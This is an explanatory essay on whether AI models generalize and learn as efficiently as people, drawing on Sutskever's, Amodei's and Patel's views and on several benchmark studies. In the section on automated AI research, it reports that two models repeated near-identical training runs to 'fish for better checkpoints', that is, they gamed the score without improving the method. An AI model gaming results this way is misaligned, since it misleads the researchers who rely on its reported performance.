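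Outsiders can't easily estimate it either. The review *AI in 2025* describes that year's apparent progress as "an unknown mixture" of real improvement, test material leaking into the training data, and training aimed at benchmarks or at common uses.

Some commenters on the interview went further than Sutskever and thought models had the opposite of the second student's "it", which they made up for with a large amount of practice. If they are right, a model will be less useful than its scores suggest even when its developer hardly targets the tests, because a given score is weaker evidence of ability when it took more practice to reach.

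Others thought Sutskever had no reason to be puzzled. Nobody had shown that benchmark scores track usefulness, they argued, so the sensible response to a gap between the two was to write better tests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), who work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lend this objection some support in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They give several reasons why scores differ from performance on real work. Test designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier models rather than people, and tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models to the test, as schools do with the SAT. Only this last reason is claim A, since the others would make scores misleading even if developers ignored benchmarks entirely.

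Hong and colleagues therefore tested models on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier trial, AI had failed every task that their colleague Anson Ho took from his own job. Developers are unlikely to have built training environments around the habits of one small research group, so this is probably a fairer test than most.

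### Two ways to close the gap

The gap between scores and real work has shrunk a lot since the interview. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

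This doesn't tell us whether models have become better at generalizing. In an invented example, a model succeeds at 80% of projects of the kinds it trained on and at 10% of all others. Its overall score can rise from 17% to 45% in two ways:

| | Share of projects covered by training | Success on covered projects | Success on other projects | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 80% | 10% | 17% |
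| After training on more kinds of project | 50% | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| After learning to generalize better | 10% | 80% | 41% | 45% |

Outsiders would need to know what the companies trained on to tell these apart, or to test models on a kind of work that nobody had thought to include in training. Training now covers more kinds of work than it used to. Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build RL environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel.

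How a model improved affects how far the improvement can go, even if a client who gets a good design won't care. Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher at dinner with the biologist said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objected that each lab prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks of its own, and that it wouldn't be worth building a training process for each one. If models have improved mainly because their training covers more tasks, progress should slow when it reaches work like this.

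Revenue has grown quickly too. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is a rate of $68 billion a year, still less than 1% of the wages of the world's knowledge workers, which Patel puts at tens of trillions of dollars.

Revenue also depends on how quickly customers adopt the models. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Patel argued that people use slow adoption to excuse missing capabilities. He said companies hire people all the time, although a new employee is riskier and slower to bring up to speed than a copy of a proven model would be. Amodei replied that large companies start using new software months after small ones because they must first get it through legal and security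 checks and explain it to thousands of developers. He agreed that the models were not yet as capable as people in general. If he is right about adoption, some of the lag that puzzled Sutskever was unrelated to the models, and some of the later growth in revenue may just come from customers catching up.

### Do people have a better way of learning?

A model could do all the work people want and still learn more slowly than a person, so none of this settles claim C. Sutskever begins his case for C with an explanation he wants to rule out, that people may learn quickly because of evolution. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and people may inherit a lot of useful structure for both. Sutskever told Patel that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time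 in his parents' house.

Mathematics and coding are recent skills, so if people learn them quickly and reliably, Sutskever argued, they probably don't owe it to inherited knowledge and may simply have "better machine learning, period". Patel pointed out that models were already better than the average person at both subjects, but Sutskever's claim was only about how well people learn them.

Sutskever's evidence from mathematics and coding makes an inherited gift for those particular subjects unlikely, but it doesn't show that people have a general learning method that developers could copy. Evolution may have given people a sense of number and space that algebra draws on. People also designed textbooks and programming languages to suit human learners.

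Sutskever suggested that a robust value function might be part of the answer. A learner driver can tell immediately how badly they are driving, without waiting for a grade. Sutskever thought emotions might help people judge their own progress in this way, and described a man who had lost his emotions to brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

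This fits awkwardly with Sutskever's remark that anything done with a value function could also be done without one, only more slowly. Under claim C, a large part of what is wrong with models is that they need too much practice, so a better value function might fix much of the problem. If so, evolution would also have a bigger role, because Sutskever thinks it built these emotions in. The emotions would help with learning in general, though, including subjects our ancestors never encountered.

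He also said human neurons might do more computation than people think. That would make matching human learning harder, and perhaps much more expensive, even with the right idea. He still thought some undiscovered principle was involved.

Some critics replied that humans don't generalize very well either. The research on chess gives them a little support, since it did not establish that chess skills transfer to distant fields. But someone who gets no help in mathematics from playing chess may still learn mathematics from far fewer examples than a model needs. The reply is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that people transfer skills easily than to the claim that they learn quickly.

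Karpathy doubts that comparing models with people makes sense. He thinks evolution shaped human brains to help a tribe survive, while developers shape models to imitate text and win rewards on puzzles, so we shouldn't expect models to resemble animals. He also thinks human intelligence is uneven in its own way. His view suggests that a model could be a poor learner by human standards and still be very capable, but it doesn't refute C.

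### Amodei's reply

Amodei largely conceded the point about sample efficiency. Patel had asked him about an argument, which he hesitantly attributed to the RL researcher Rich Sutton, that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and custom environments to learn Excel. Sutskever's argument is similar. Amodei called the gap a genuine puzzle, because models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and people never see that many. Someone who heard 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would have heard about 800 million by the age of fifteen, and a trillion is more than a thousand times that. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the gap, since a child also learns by seeing and touching things.

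But Amodei doubted that the puzzle mattered much. A model starts from random numbers, whereas evolution has already organised a newborn's brain, so he placed pre-training somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. On this view, it is fairer to compare a teenager's ten hours of driving with what a trained model picks up from the material in its context window, which can run to a million tokens, than with the model's whole training. Amodei thought models learned well from such material, though he called this a little weaker and shorter-term than human learning on the job.

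Amodei also expected RL on a wider range of tasks to improve generalization, as a wider range of text had in pre-training. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalize well to other text. GPT-2 was trained on a wide sample of web pages, and Amodei recalled it continuing a pattern of house sizes and prices that it had never seen, in effect working out a rough formula. He said RL was broadening in the same way, from contest mathematics to coding to many other tasks, and that Anthropic builds environments to improve generalization, not to teach each skill separately.

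That is a forecast based on a precedent, and Anthropic's business depends on it. The experiments that varied RL tasks found only weak evidence that variety improves performance on other tasks, but they may have been too small to show a change like the one between GPT-1 and GPT-2.

### Why teach skills that a model could learn on the job?

In his December essay, Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job, the companies have no reason to train them beforehand to use particular software, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not close. He took the money spent on environments as a sign that the companies expect poor generalization to continue.

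He was unconvinced by the reply that this training will produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn as people do. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that had defeated people for decades. He also argued that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides.

But a company can reasonably do both. An environment that pays for itself within a year is worth building even if models that learn on the job make it obsolete in two. Teaching a common skill once is also cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepted this for tools like web browsers, but said most jobs also require a lot of company-specific knowledge.

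The training may also be a step towards learning on the job, which requires skills such as keeping useful notes and noticing that an approach has failed. Developers could reward a model for improving over repeated attempts at an unfamiliar task. Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually, with companies releasing an early version in 2026 and human-level learning taking perhaps another 5 to 10 years. If he is right, his two options leave out a middle case, in which models may spend years learning a little on the job while still needing a lot of training beforehand.

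Some models now show signs of such partial progress. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports a test in which models play a board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over the ten games, and the gains are now almost as large as people's. This result is good evidence against a strong version of claim C, because the test measures how much a model improves with practice, not how much it already knows. But the test covers only ten plays of one game, while Patel's video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like.

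### Can models do original research?

If Patel's critics are right about automated researchers, models should be able to discover better training methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this by giving two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asking for a new way to train models after pre-training. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's brought no improvement.

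Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). The reward hackers here were the models rather than the researchers, because the models improved the score without improving the method.

The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but they still didn't match its result, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty. However, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later training of a smaller OpenAI model by itself, from a fairly vague prompt. Models may become useful at running a training process before they can invent a better one.

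Owen and Bye set a high bar by choosing a human method that had worked. Most researchers given the same time and no internet access would probably not have matched it either. Because no people attempted the same task, the test can't show that models are worse at research than people. But it is evidence against the hope that current models could already solve the problem of learning for their developers.

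Models have done far better in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Claim A can't explain this, because developers could not have trained models on answers that nobody had. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the models weren't just searching for counterexamples.

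This is real generalization, from solved problems to unsolved ones, but within a subject that models have practised enormously. Sutskever's first student also reached the top of a field through practice. Mathematics also suits RL particularly well because a program can check many answers and some complete proofs, whereas testing a new training method requires slow, noisy experiments. The results show that a model can surpass leading experts in a field, but not how much practice it needed compared with a person.

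### What SSI has shown

Sutskever's company, SSI, could provide a more direct test of claim C. In November 2025 he told Patel that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself "and anyone else" that its approach was correct. Nvidia's investment the following July suggests that Nvidia was convinced, but the public still had nothing to test. SiliconANGLE reported that SSI would get access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform.

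In August there were rumours of a first model from SSI. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, traces them to a handful of people. The investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that SSI planned to release a model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the SSI investor a16z, said he had been given access to what would be the year's most important model release, but didn't name the model. The commentator Andrew Curran then passed on an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. The next day Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a launch might be close.

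None of these reports included a result. Even a very high benchmark score from SSI would be weak evidence for Sutskever's idea, since other companies get such scores with the methods he criticised. Better evidence would be a model that learned an unfamiliar job from about as much practice as a person needs.
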